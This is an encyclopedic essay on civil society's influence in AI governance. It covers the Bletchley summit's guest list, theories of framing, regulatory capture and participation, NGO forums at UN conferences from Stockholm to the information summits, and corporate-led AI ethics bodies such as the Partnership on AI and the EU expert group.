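# Civil society in AI governance and the corporate framing of AI safety

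## Civil society, corporate framing and how influence is judged

Civil society means organised groups that belong neither to the state nor to business, such as charities, trade unions, rights groups and campaigns. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, international agreements and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Civil-society organisations try to shape it by writing open letters, commenting on draft laws and holding their own meetings alongside official ones. The companies that build AI systems are active in the same forums, usually with more money and nearly always with better access to the systems. Much of the argument between the two is about which dangers should be called "AI safety" issues and whose knowledge of them should count.

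Claims about who is winning that argument are hard to check. The tools for checking them come mostly from fields outside AI: communication research, the study of American regulators, urban planning and environmental diplomacy.

### Who counts as civil society

The definition is hard to apply to an actual list of organisations. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which lists confirmed attendees of the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, puts 46 bodies under the heading "Academia and civil society". About 19 remain after excluding the universities, the academies, the academic and publicly funded research bodies and one intergovernmental commission. Two of these have corporate origins: Cohere for AI was the research lab of the company Cohere, and technology companies founded the Partnership on AI. Three are large policy think tanks. Seven more study catastrophic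 risks from AI or fund such work, among them the Centre for AI Safety and the funder Open Philanthropy. If "civil society" means groups that speak for people affected by technology, about seven qualify, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The list includes no trade unions, and it places Apollo Research, a group that tests models for dangerous behaviour, among the companies.

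Other sources treat academics as separate from civil society. A few weeks before the summit, UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) described them as two groups attending alongside ministers and chief executives. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, sorted commenters on American AI rules into six types, with universities and trade associations both separate from civil society.

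These choices matter because organisers cite attendance as proof of openness. Governments often describe their meetings as multistakeholder processes, in which companies, civil society and academics take part alongside officials, whether or not they have a say in the decision. *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024) points out that civil society usually qualifies as a stakeholder, but nobody has settled who has a stake or who may speak for it. An organiser can therefore report a large civil-society share even when the groups that object to the agenda hold hardly any seats. AI-safety non-profits are formally independent and belong in the definition of civil society, as unions do. But many of them agree with the leading companies that the gravest dangers lie in future models, so their presence is weak evidence that anyone at the meeting disputed that view.

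### Framing and agenda-setting

To frame an issue is to present it so that some causes, dangers and remedies stand out more than others. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that a frame defines a problem, diagnoses its cause, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. Framing can have a large effect on people's choices. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When people were told that the first programme would save 200, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble, but only 22 per cent did when told that 400 would die under the same programme.

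"Safety" can similarly be read in two ways. It can mean a technical property of a model. The problem is then a system that behaves in ways its developers did not intend because of how it was trained or tested, and the remedy is better engineering. The experts are the people who have access to the model, many of whom work for the company that made it. Safety can also mean a question of who holds power over people's lives. When a benefits office cuts off a claimant because of a computed score, the software may be working exactly as its designers intended. The problem is that the claimant cannot see or contest the score. The remedies are rights of appeal, legal liability, a union agreement, or a decision not to buy the system, and the experts include the claimant's lawyer.

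*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) argued for shifting attention from machines and their biases to people and the risks to their rights. It cited a survey of 146 papers on bias in language-processing models, which found only limited discussion of why bias is harmful, or to whom. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google Research and DeepMind, so a person's employer doesn't reliably predict how they will frame the issue. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, the technology strategist Rachel Coldicutt made the related argument that safety is a social problem.

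Corporate framing here means framing that originates with companies or is spread mainly by them, whether or not it is sincere or correct. The technical reading of safety could therefore be both corporate and true. Entman warns that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it changes anyone's mind. A hundred company posts about model safety are good evidence of what companies wrote, but showing that the posts changed ministers' thinking requires further evidence.

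Agenda-setting is influence over which questions come up, rather than how people answer them. It overlaps with framing, because what a frame leaves out can drop from discussion altogether. Entman's example is the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991. Politicians argued over whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first and go to war later, and by tacit agreement almost nobody argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists did not treat views outside that choice as news, so those views won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to widen the choice or defend its limits. In a 2024 interview study of AI policy, most of the experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence. Ki and colleagues concluded from six interviews with people who had worked on Europe's two AI treaties and laws that civil-society groups with little say in formal drafting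 could still set agendas from outside through advocacy and public pressure.

### Regulatory capture

Capture is a more serious charge. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, apply the word where regulation is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Showing capture therefore requires evidence of what the industry intended and did, as well as evidence that it benefited. The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article made capture a standard theory, had told researchers to infer a law's purpose from its effects, by finding out who gained. But another economist, Roger Noll, observed that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some.

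Carpenter and Moss give the example of the federal standard for cotton dust in American textile mills. Once the large firms complied with it, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that they now valued the rule as a barrier against newcomers. He may be right, but inertia, broad public support for the rule, or the general difficulty of changing American law would also have left it unchanged. An industry may also benefit by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well.

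Suppose, then, that a government requires a licence to train the most capable AI models. Large developers can afford the paperwork and small rivals cannot, so the rule suits the large ones. On Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic who calls this capture has to do three things:

- say what the public interest requires, in terms that somebody could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
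- show that the companies intended the move and acted for it, effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

For AI, the difficulty starts with the first item on the list. Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone will see the licence as a public good that happens to please incumbents, while someone who thinks that danger is remote will see it as a barrier to competitors. Lobbying records can't settle this disagreement. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may lead researchers to miss real cases, but they accept this because they think over-diagnosis is far more common.

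Opponents of regulation also use the word "capture". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that firms such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. This is one of his reasons for leaving AI largely to existing contract, injury and fraud law. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would do better with no rule or an entirely new one, from weak capture, where industry influence dilutes a rule that still does more good than harm. Only strong capture is a reason to do without a rule, so an argument like Dickinson's needs evidence of how strong the capture would be.

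At least one suspected mechanism of influence can be measured. In "information capture", well-resourced parties gain control over a decision by giving regulators so much technical material that others cannot keep up. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in 2,664 public comments on 40 American AI proposals and requests for information. After controlling for length, they found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society supplied significantly more research and legal sources. This counts against the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, but the study did not examine private meetings.

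### The ladder of participation

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked forms of public involvement by how much power citizens hold over the outcome. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, an American federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and had seen many meetings that changed nothing. The bottom two of the ladder's eight rungs are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use meetings to win people over or correct them. She classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. Citizens hear and speak at these levels, and under placation a chosen few sit on committees, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

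Informing is a largely one-way flow from officials to the public. Before Bletchley, the web page for the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) outlined the meeting's scope and objectives, and the government announced a question-and-answer session on LinkedIn. People could ask questions, but officials did not have to negotiate with them. In the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials also promised that people could contribute to an "inclusive debate" beforehand, but they reserved the summit itself for a small number of participants. The civil-society guests among those participants were closer to the rung of placation.

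People who respond to a consultation have no assurance that their opinions will count. American agencies must invite and consider written comments before they issue a rule, and the proposals that Tran and colleagues studied drew 13,698 comments. The researchers set aside 10,452 as too short to have much substance, and four fifths of those came from individuals. They also cite Love, a scholar who analysed 854 federal rules on all subjects from 2017 to 2023 and found that the binding text did not change in about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

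Citizens begin to share control at the level Arnstein calls partnership. Her best example is Philadelphia, where the city produced an application of more than 400 pages for Model Cities money and asked a hastily called meeting of community leaders to endorse it. They refused, threatened a protest, and came back with their own section on participation, which the city adopted word for word. The residents' organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, over $20,000 a month for staff and technicians, and a veto over any plan before it went to the city council. No AI summit has offered anything comparable. The equivalent would be a national AI safety institute that gave unions and claimants' groups five of the eleven seats on its board, a budget for their own engineers, and the power to hold back a testing standard until the board had met their objections.

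About 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and all but one of them did so because angry residents forced them to. This is a fair argument for organising outside official processes.

Arnstein knew that the ladder was crude. She wrote that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc and that real programmes might need 150 rungs. She also left out obstacles such as paternalism among officials and the difficulty citizens have in building a group that represents their neighbourhood. That difficulty is worse in AI, where the participants are often professional staff of charities that have no members to answer to. The ladder also covers only citizens and officials, while AI governance has at least one more party, the companies. A group could win half the seats on a government committee and still have no power over a company that the committee does not regulate.

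### What a forum can achieve, and the evidence for it

Ki and colleagues object that the ladder measures only the extent and level of involvement, not what civil-society groups achieve. Groups can get results from a low rung or none from a high one. It helps to distinguish four things that a forum may achieve, whether it is an official meeting or a parallel forum, held before or alongside the official meeting and outside its programme.

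Attendance is the easiest to prove and the least informative. A participant list is enough to prove it, but doesn't show who spoke or who listened. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, in *The Role of Green NGOs in Promoting Climate Compliance*, complain that studies of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have often confused influence with access, activities or resources. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, set a stricter test, under which an NGO has influence when it intentionally passes on information that changes how negotiators behave.

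A change of agenda means that officials take up a question they would otherwise have left alone. The evidence is a series of programmes or briefing papers in which the topic is absent before the forum and present after it, preferably with testimony from whoever added it. A change of text can be traced by comparing successive drafts of a declaration or bill with what the campaigners submitted. *A framework of NGO inside and outside strategies in the commercial determinants of health*, a review of work in other fields, describes an NGO that secured amendments to parliamentary bills so that communities affected by mining would receive compensation. The review also includes changes of conduct, such as an American newspaper company that stopped carrying advertisements for particular weapons after NGOs put pressure on it. Most campaigners ultimately care about conduct, which can change without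 any new text. It takes the longest to assess, because the records of what a company or agency did before and after must cover enough time to show whether it adopted a new practice or only announced one.

Each of these except attendance raises a problem of causation. In reading notes for an MIT course, Greenspan describes the two methods that Betsill and Corell recommend. The first is process tracing, which means compiling a chronological record from documents, interviews and observation to establish each link between what a group did and what followed. The second is counterfactual analysis, which means asking what would have happened if the group had done nothing.

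Suppose that on Monday a parallel forum calls for a clause on workers' rights, and Thursday's summit declaration contains one. If the previous month's draft already had the clause, the forum did not put it there. If Tuesday's draft lacked it and a delegate recalls proposing it with the forum's paper in hand, there is good evidence that the forum influenced the text. That evidence is weaker if three governments had been demanding the same clause all year. Campaigners may also succeed in stopping officials from deleting a sentence, which can be detected only by checking the drafts and considering what would have happened without the campaign. This standard is close to the one that Carpenter and Moss set for capture. Someone who won't conclude that companies wrote a rule just because it suits them should be equally slow to credit a charity with a clause just because the charity asked for it.

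### The main meetings

Six international meetings recur in these disputes:

- 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park: AI Safety Summit, on "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models of the day; a minister told the UK Parliament that 28 governments signed its declaration.
- 21–22 May 2024, Seoul: AI Seoul Summit, with South Korea and the United Kingdom as joint hosts, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024).
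- 10–11 February 2025, Paris: AI Action Summit, which France and India chaired together.
- February 2026, New Delhi: AI Impact Summit, with India as host.
- July 2026, Geneva: Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations meeting.
- 2027, Geneva: the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley, due to take place with Switzerland as host.

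## Forums beside United Nations conferences from 1972 to 2005

Civil-society groups were holding forums beside United Nations conferences decades before the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI. The practice took shape at an environmental conference in 1972 and spread to meetings on human rights, women's rights and, by 2003, the internet. Political scientists who studied whether these forums changed anything mostly found that the groups had their best chance of influencing the outcome early on, and that governments shut them out once serious bargaining began.

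### Stockholm, 1972

Delegates from 114 governments met in Stockholm from 5 to 16 June 1972 for the UN Conference on the Human Environment. Sweden, the host, wanted a more open meeting than the UN usually held. Andreas Grieger, in a 2012 history for the Environment and Society Portal, writes that an unprecedented number of activists and NGOs came. The number was small by later standards. Clark, Friedman and Hochstetler (1998), in *The Sovereign Limits of Global Civil Society*, cite estimates of 255 to 298 NGO observers. Björk (1996), in *The emergence of popular participation in world politics*, argues that this was the first intergovernmental meeting where lay people could take part directly and in large numbers. Protesters had gone to earlier meetings, such as the World Bank's in Copenhagen in 1970, but had almost no contact with the delegates inside.

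The best-documented of the parallel events, the Environment Forum, was the Swedish government's idea. It ran during the conference at the National School of Art and was originally open only to invited organisations. According to *Environment Forum*, a page on the Swedish popular-movements website Folkrörelser och Protester, the guest list heavily favoured rich countries until Swedish youth and UN associations complained and the organisers widened it at the last minute. The wider guest list changed the debate. Many Northern groups thought the main problem was that the poor had too many children, while the Southern groups thought it was that the rich consumed too much. One Southern group protested publicly during a debate and got the programme changed. The forum also published a daily newspaper during the conference.

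Activists ran a separate People's Forum. Survivors of the Minamata disaster, a mass poisoning in Japan, came to Stockholm, as did veterans of the Vietnam War, in which American forces had sprayed defoliants over forests and fields. The Swedish government officially welcomed the forum, but BBC News' *Stockholm* notes that it puzzled some delegates.

Business interests were also involved. According to Björk, the two groups that worked longest to shape relations between activists and officials at Stockholm were the Aspen Institute, an American think tank that ran seminars for executives, and a Swedish theosophical youth group with contacts in poorer countries.

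### Rio and Beijing

The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro drew some 18,000 NGO participants, according to *Sovereign Limits and Regional Opportunities for Global Civil Society in Latin America* (Friedman, Hochstetler and Clark, 2001). The NGOs held their own conference, the Global Forum, alongside the official one. Latin Americans made up 41 per cent of those attending, Asians 12 per cent and Africans 4 per cent. Far fewer Latin Americans had attended the four preparatory sessions, which took place in other parts of the world. The location therefore strongly influenced who represented "global" civil society.

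Access to officials varied by country. A Costa Rican NGO wrote its government's entire national report for the summit, while Brazil opened its report to public comment only a week before submitting it. At the last preparatory session, in New York in March 1992, some Latin American groups tried to run a parallel process. Nineteen people came to the first meeting, because most NGOs were focusing on the official talks. Government delegates who stopped by said they were progressive but had no time to set out their positions in detail. According to the groups' own report, time was short partly because too many NGOs had spoken for too long.

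The Global Forum produced the People's Earth Declaration, which accused political leaders of "fine tuning" an economic system that served the few. Most Latin American heads of state who spoke at the summit asked for fairer trade, technology and money, and none suggested that their country's economic model needed substantial change.

The forum beside the 1995 women's conference in Beijing was bigger still. Friedman and colleagues report that the 1,500 women from Latin America and the Caribbean made up 5 per cent of those attending, which implies a total of about 30,000. But the Chinese government put the forum in Huairou, at least an hour by bus from the official conference. Tabbush's (2005) research review, *Civil Society in United Nations Conferences*, links this to a backlash by governments after feminist groups won much of what they wanted at the 1994 Cairo population conference. Governments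 had also excluded NGOs from the final preparatory session in March 1995.

About 1,800 organisations were accredited to lobby at the conference itself. Some Latin American leaders tried to attend both the conference and the forum, carrying news from the official talks back to a regional tent in Huairou. The tent's closing declaration endorsed lobbying and negotiation. Virginia Vargas, who had co-ordinated much of the region's preparation, was given time to address the governments. She read the opening sentences of her speech, unfurled a banner calling for transparency, new resources and economic justice, and stood in silence until her time ran out.

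### The World Summit on the Information Society

The UN held its World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Global Policy Forum, which monitored the UN, called NGO participation in Geneva sparse. A campaigner writing in ALAI's *WSIS* (2003) thought civil society had never come together in such numbers on information and communication. Both could be right, since few NGOs had previously worked on the subject.

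Companies and civil-society groups were observers, who could speak in some debates but had no part in the final decisions. In November 2003, while governments were still negotiating, civil-society representatives gave delegates a paper called "Essential Benchmarks", listing what they wanted in the official text. They expanded it into a full declaration, the WSIS Civil Society Plenary's *Shaping Information Societies for Human Needs* (2003), and adopted it unanimously on 8 December, two days before the summit opened. They said the summit documents did not adequately reflect their views and proposed their declaration as part of the official outcome. It appeared on the summit's website. The benchmarks had arrived early enough to influence the governments' text, but the declaration had little chance of changing it so close to the summit.

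The second statement, WSIS Civil Society's *Much more could have been achieved* (2005), was an evaluation published a month after the Tunis summit. The groups reported that four years of pressure had won them the right to speak in plenaries and sub-committees, and eventually to observe the drafting groups. They welcomed the new Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion body they had been requesting since 2003. They were unhappy that the Tunis Commitment left out a reference to privacy that had been in the Geneva text. Some had also planned a "Citizens' Summit" in Tunis but were prevented from holding it.

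### Why organisers wanted their own forums

One reason was that people affected by a decision know things that officials do not. A diplomat could read about Minamata, but the survivors had lived through both the poisoning and the company's attempt to hide it. The WSIS Civil Society Plenary similarly argued that the people who will use a technology should help to design it, because harm discovered late in the design process is usually very hard to correct.

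Organisers also appealed to legitimacy. The Plenary objected to small groups of powerful governments and companies designing rules and then exporting them to the world "as faits accomplis". Tabbush reports that international organisations, in turn, invited civil society partly to recover legitimacy for their decisions.

A forum also gave scattered groups a chance to agree on a position. Observers get few speaking slots, and many groups with separate demands are easy to ignore. In Burch's 2024 retrospective on the Geneva declaration, *Shaping information societies for human needs*, one of the co-ordinators describes a "Content and Themes Group" that met twice a day during the preparatory sessions to settle common positions, distribute speaking slots, monitor the official meetings and plan lobbying. In the last days, the president of the summit asked the group to summarise civil society's "red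 lines".

A rival agenda also gives journalists a conflict to report. One organiser of the Asian groups in Geneva told IPS, a news agency, that they had come to "carve our own space" and tell stories that governments and companies sometimes did not want to hear. Such publicity may matter, since Rietig (2015), in *Public pressure versus lobbying*, concludes that advocacy groups have had most influence on climate negotiations when they worked with the media to mobilise public pressure.

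Surveys suggest that most participants cared more about meeting each other. Pianta and Silva (2003), in *Globalisers from Below*, asked organisations why they went to international civil-society events. Two thirds of the answers mentioned building networks and half mentioned developing alternative proposals. Only about a fifth mentioned working with the media, and similar shares mentioned putting pressure on institutions or protesting. The survey drew just 147 usable replies, mainly from well-structured organisations, but an earlier one at the 1995 social summit in Copenhagen had similar results. Tabbush reports that 52 per cent of NGOs there came to strengthen their own organisation, 40 per cent to influence their own government and 36 per cent to alter the final text. A forum can therefore give many participants what they came for without changing the official document. UNRISD's *UN World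 Summits and Civil Society Engagement* found that summits could do a lot for civil society in the host country, but that the gains didn't always last.

### How governments kept control

Clark and colleagues compared NGO participation at Rio, at the 1993 human rights conference in Vienna and at Beijing to find out whether a "global civil society" existed. Two of the three researchers had observed many of the meetings in person. They set a demanding standard. NGOs had to come from all parts of the world and have regular access to governments and to each other, and the governments and NGOs had to develop some shared understanding of the issues.

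The conferences met this standard only in part. Northern NGOs dominated, and governments often restricted NGOs' access in the later stages. The rules made it easy to restrict access. In the preparations for Rio and other conferences, the UN gave official sessions one of three labels. At "formal" meetings, where governments made statements for the record, NGOs could attend, lobby and sometimes speak. At "formal informal" meetings, they could attend if the chair agreed. They had no systematic access to "informal" meetings, which included most of the sessions in which governments negotiated. An organiser could therefore truthfully call a conference open to NGOs even if they were not in the room when governments settled the wording.

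Governments also invoked sovereignty to cut off debate, particularly over economic models and relations between men and women. They had less reason to do so over general expressions of concern about poverty, which committed them to nothing. In their later *Sovereignty, Democracy, and Global Civil Society*, Friedman, Hochstetler and Clark found that NGOs had become noticeably better at building networks and bringing about change in UN processes. States were still using sovereignty to protect their material interests and cultural identity.

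### Tracing influence

Showing that a particular NGO changed a particular outcome requires closer study. In *NGO diplomacy*, Betsill and Corell (2008) brought together studies of several environmental negotiations, including those on the Kyoto climate protocol, the Cartagena protocol on biosafety and the desertification convention, so that researchers could compare them within one framework. The book builds on their earlier test of influence, which combines process tracing with asking what would have happened without the NGO.

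Latin American governments met in San José, Costa Rica, in January 1993, before the Vienna conference. NGOs had gathered the day before to co-ordinate their lobbying. They submitted written analyses and met the governments' drafting committee to comment on the draft declaration. The final version called for a UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Friedman and colleagues trace that call to the NGOs' input. The Vienna conference did not create the post, but the UN General Assembly approved it in its next session. There is good evidence that the call followed the NGOs' input, but weaker evidence that the governments would not have made it otherwise, because they already favoured spending more on human rights at the international level.

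The same NGOs also wanted governments to investigate and punish those responsible for past violence, but they got almost nothing on this demand. The governments listed impunity among the obstacles to human rights and did not say who should prosecute anyone. The groups, the meeting and the access were the same for both demands, but the political risk was different. A new UN official in Geneva threatened few people in power at home, while prosecutions might have reached soldiers and officials in the governments' own countries.

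Tabbush finds wide agreement that the best time to influence a conference is before it opens, during national preparations and preparatory sessions. San José fits that finding, and also suggests that groups do better when they can see a draft and propose something specific enough to add to it, such as a High Commissioner. Drafters can do little with a general demand, such as one for a different model of development.

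Allied governments also help NGOs. Some researchers consider seats on national delegations the most important channel of NGO influence at Rio, though the people who took them might have to tone down their criticism at home. In Beijing, NGO representatives sat on most Latin American delegations, yet half of the region's governments sided with the Vatican on gender relations. A seat on a delegation evidently does not guarantee that the government agrees. Tabbush adds that NGOs do best on subjects that the public cares about, that are cheap to act on and that do not threaten national security.

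These conditions are hard to separate. A government that already likes a proposal is more likely to show the proposal's supporters an early draft, so early access may partly result from agreement rather than cause it. Rietig's finding about public pressure also complicates the advice to work quietly on the text, at least for climate talks.

### Two objections

Critics say that the people who attend these forums, unlike politicians, are not elected. Groups with money and good English are also the most likely to attend. Clark and colleagues cite a survey of 500 NGOs that attended or wished to attend UN conferences, in which 76 per cent felt restricted by larger NGOs and 71 per cent by Northern ones. At the information summit, some developing-country governments resisted wider access for observers because they feared that Northern groups and companies would dominate.

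WSIS Civil Society replied that the remedy was to strengthen groups from poorer countries. Forums have sometimes corrected the imbalance themselves. In Vienna, participants from around 1,500 organisations objected that NGOs based in Geneva and New York had dominated the planning, and the committee responsible dissolved and re-formed with more local and regional members. By one estimate, over 70 per cent of the NGOs in Vienna were small Southern groups participating globally for the first time. These changes don't make a forum as representative as a parliament, but it doesn't need to be if its organisers claim to offer knowledge that governments lack. The objection is much stronger when they claim to speak for the world's people.

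The other objection, which comes largely from within civil society, is that governments may have already made their decision, and a lively forum next door lets them say that they consulted everyone. CIVICUS's *Towards a democratic multilateralism* complains that international institutions consult selectively and superficially, favouring larger, wealthier or less critical organisations, and that access does not usually lead to influence. Arnstein had made much the same complaint about American cities.

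Organisers have tried to counter this by publicly withholding their consent. At the end of the Rio summit, one Latin American forum declared that governments had failed to follow the UN's instruction to include independent organisations, and therefore bore sole responsibility for the documents. A separate declaration like the one in Geneva has a similar effect, because nobody can then cite the groups' attendance as agreement. Burch adds that even a non-binding UN text gives campaigners something to hold governments to afterwards, which is a reason to stay and fight over the wording.

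That reply is more convincing for a single summit than for a permanent body, where groups have to keep attending to have any say. The Internet Governance Forum was among civil society's clearest gains from Tunis. In 2024, Burch still thought it useful for sharing and debating ideas, but wrote that digital corporations had gained major influence over it and had even funded some of civil society's contributions.

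## Companies and the ethics of AI from 2016 to 2022

At the UN's information summits, companies and civil-society groups both observed a process that governments ran. When AI became a public issue about a decade later, large companies set up one of the main forums themselves, and civil-society groups joined as members. People then usually called the subject "AI ethics" or "responsible AI", and "AI safety" was still a specialist term. The period ended with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the period's figures on news coverage and research funding are now historical.

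### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016, as a non-profit organisation that would improve public understanding of AI and recommend best practices on matters such as fairness, privacy and reliability. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported that it did not intend to lobby governments, and thought that one of its aims was to calm public fears. Suleyman (2016), writing for Google's AI lab DeepMind in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, hoped for "new models of engagement, collaboration, and accountability".

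SiliconANGLE reported that the founding companies had to contribute money and research resources, but the bylaws require as many directors from non-profits as from companies, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Apple joined as a founder in January 2017, when the board also gained six independent members. TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership* lists Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) among the six, but also Dario Amodei of OpenAI, an AI developer that was then a non-profit. The Partnership on AI announced an early round of new members that included fourteen non-profits, among them the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and UNICEF. VentureBeat (2020) reported that it had grown to more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups.

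Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019, writing at the time that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and needed binding safeguards behind them. It resigned in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had not found that the Partnership changed the companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted human rights impact assessments and an outright ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and saw no prospect that the Partnership would support either.

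The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that its programmes had been running for only two years. She said corporate members had already made some incremental changes, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a challenge to detect deepfakes. She also believed that the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but she declined to name them, which made the claim hard for outsiders to check.

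The Partnership on AI worked by consensus, and any such body would have struggled to agree on facial recognition. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were campaigning for bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers. The Partnership published educational material on the technology but took no position on its use. In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling it to American police. The timing suggests that public pressure mattered more than discussion inside the Partnership, though the companies may have had other reasons. Non-profit directors held half the seats on the Partnership's board, but the board had no authority over what Amazon sold.

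### The EU expert group and its red lines

Companies also had many of the seats on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members were to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policy and investment. In slides for the European Parliament, Thomas Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, counted 23 people from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 26 industry representatives, including those from lobby associations. Metzinger's categories add up to 52, so he presumably counted three lobbyists under academia or civil society.

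The chairman of the EU's AI ethics group sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, objected that the group had no academic expert on data protection. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the Commission refused a request for the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

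Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", or things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed to remove the term from the document. The final guidelines, which the Commission presented on 8 April 2019, contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". They refer to "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

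Pachl gave a similar account, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, had made sure that the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, also backed Metzinger, but he was not a neutral witness, because the two had worked together on text that the group rejected. The final wording confirms that the red lines were removed, but the evidence that industry removed them is the testimony of two members who had lost the argument. Their accounts agree, however, and Bonefeld-Dahl did not contradict them. Industry was not entirely united either, since Bergmann worked for a company and had helped to draw up the list.

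Academics pushed for another deletion. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, including the possibility of AI systems becoming intelligent enough to act independently of people. Metzinger thought this was very unlikely but not something to ignore. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, and only a footnote survived. The group, in which industry held half the seats, therefore gave almost no space in 2019 to the kind of danger that governments would discuss at Bletchley in 2023.

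The guidelines were still more specific than most earlier codes. Under them, developers should assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before building it, and people should be able to demand an explanation when AI decisively affects their lives. Nobody faced a penalty for ignoring the guidelines. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject.

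### Ethics washing

Metzinger called what he had seen "ethics washing", which his slides define as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. This definition excludes a company that publishes weak principles out of laziness, because it is not trying to hold off a law. Metzinger thought politicians engaged in ethics washing too. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he accused technology firms of paying for university research to create an illusion of action. Wagner, in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, linked ethics washing to "ethics shopping", a term an EU advisory group had used for moving AI development to places with lower ethical standards.

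As with regulatory capture, the charge requires evidence of intent, and in the expert group's case the intent is unclear. The group was also supposed to discuss legislation, but it suspended those talks in November 2018. The delay benefited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, but Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines.

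Defenders saw the principles as preparation for something firmer. In *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence*, Renda (2019), a member of the group, emphasised that organisations would test the guidelines in a large pilot exercise rather than just read a list of values. Metzinger called the guidelines an "excellent first step" in his slides. He still defended ethical standards in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), arguing that Europe had already lost parts of the technology race and could compete by making AI that people had reason to trust. He objected to who had written these standards and to the lack of any law to enforce them.

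A different defence concerns how ethics affects engineers. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, argued that ethical advice changes practice only when it comes from people close to those building the systems, and that such advice has to be narrow and pragmatic. More radical demands need some distance from industry and usually have little effect. Strong prohibitions may backfire, because people resist constraints that seem imposed from outside. If this is right, a list of red lines might have made developers less willing to use the guidelines. The argument is weaker against putting red lines into law, because a regulator can enforce a ban that developers dislike.

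Voluntary principles also spread quickly. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and six non-members endorsed them. That June, the G20, which includes China and Russia, agreed on non-binding principles based on them. By contrast, the United States, Russia and others had blocked formal negotiations on limiting autonomous weapons in 2018, as Daly and colleagues note. Governments may have accepted the principles so readily because they gave up little.

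Other critics thought Europe already had suitable standards. Molavi (2019) pointed to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an established alternative and argued that the next step had to be law enforcement. The Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, ten months after the guidelines. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a fellow ethicist from the group, criticized it in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, complaining that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. But the Commission proposed a binding law in 2021, and the resulting AI Act bans some forms of social scoring, one of the practices on Metzinger's list.

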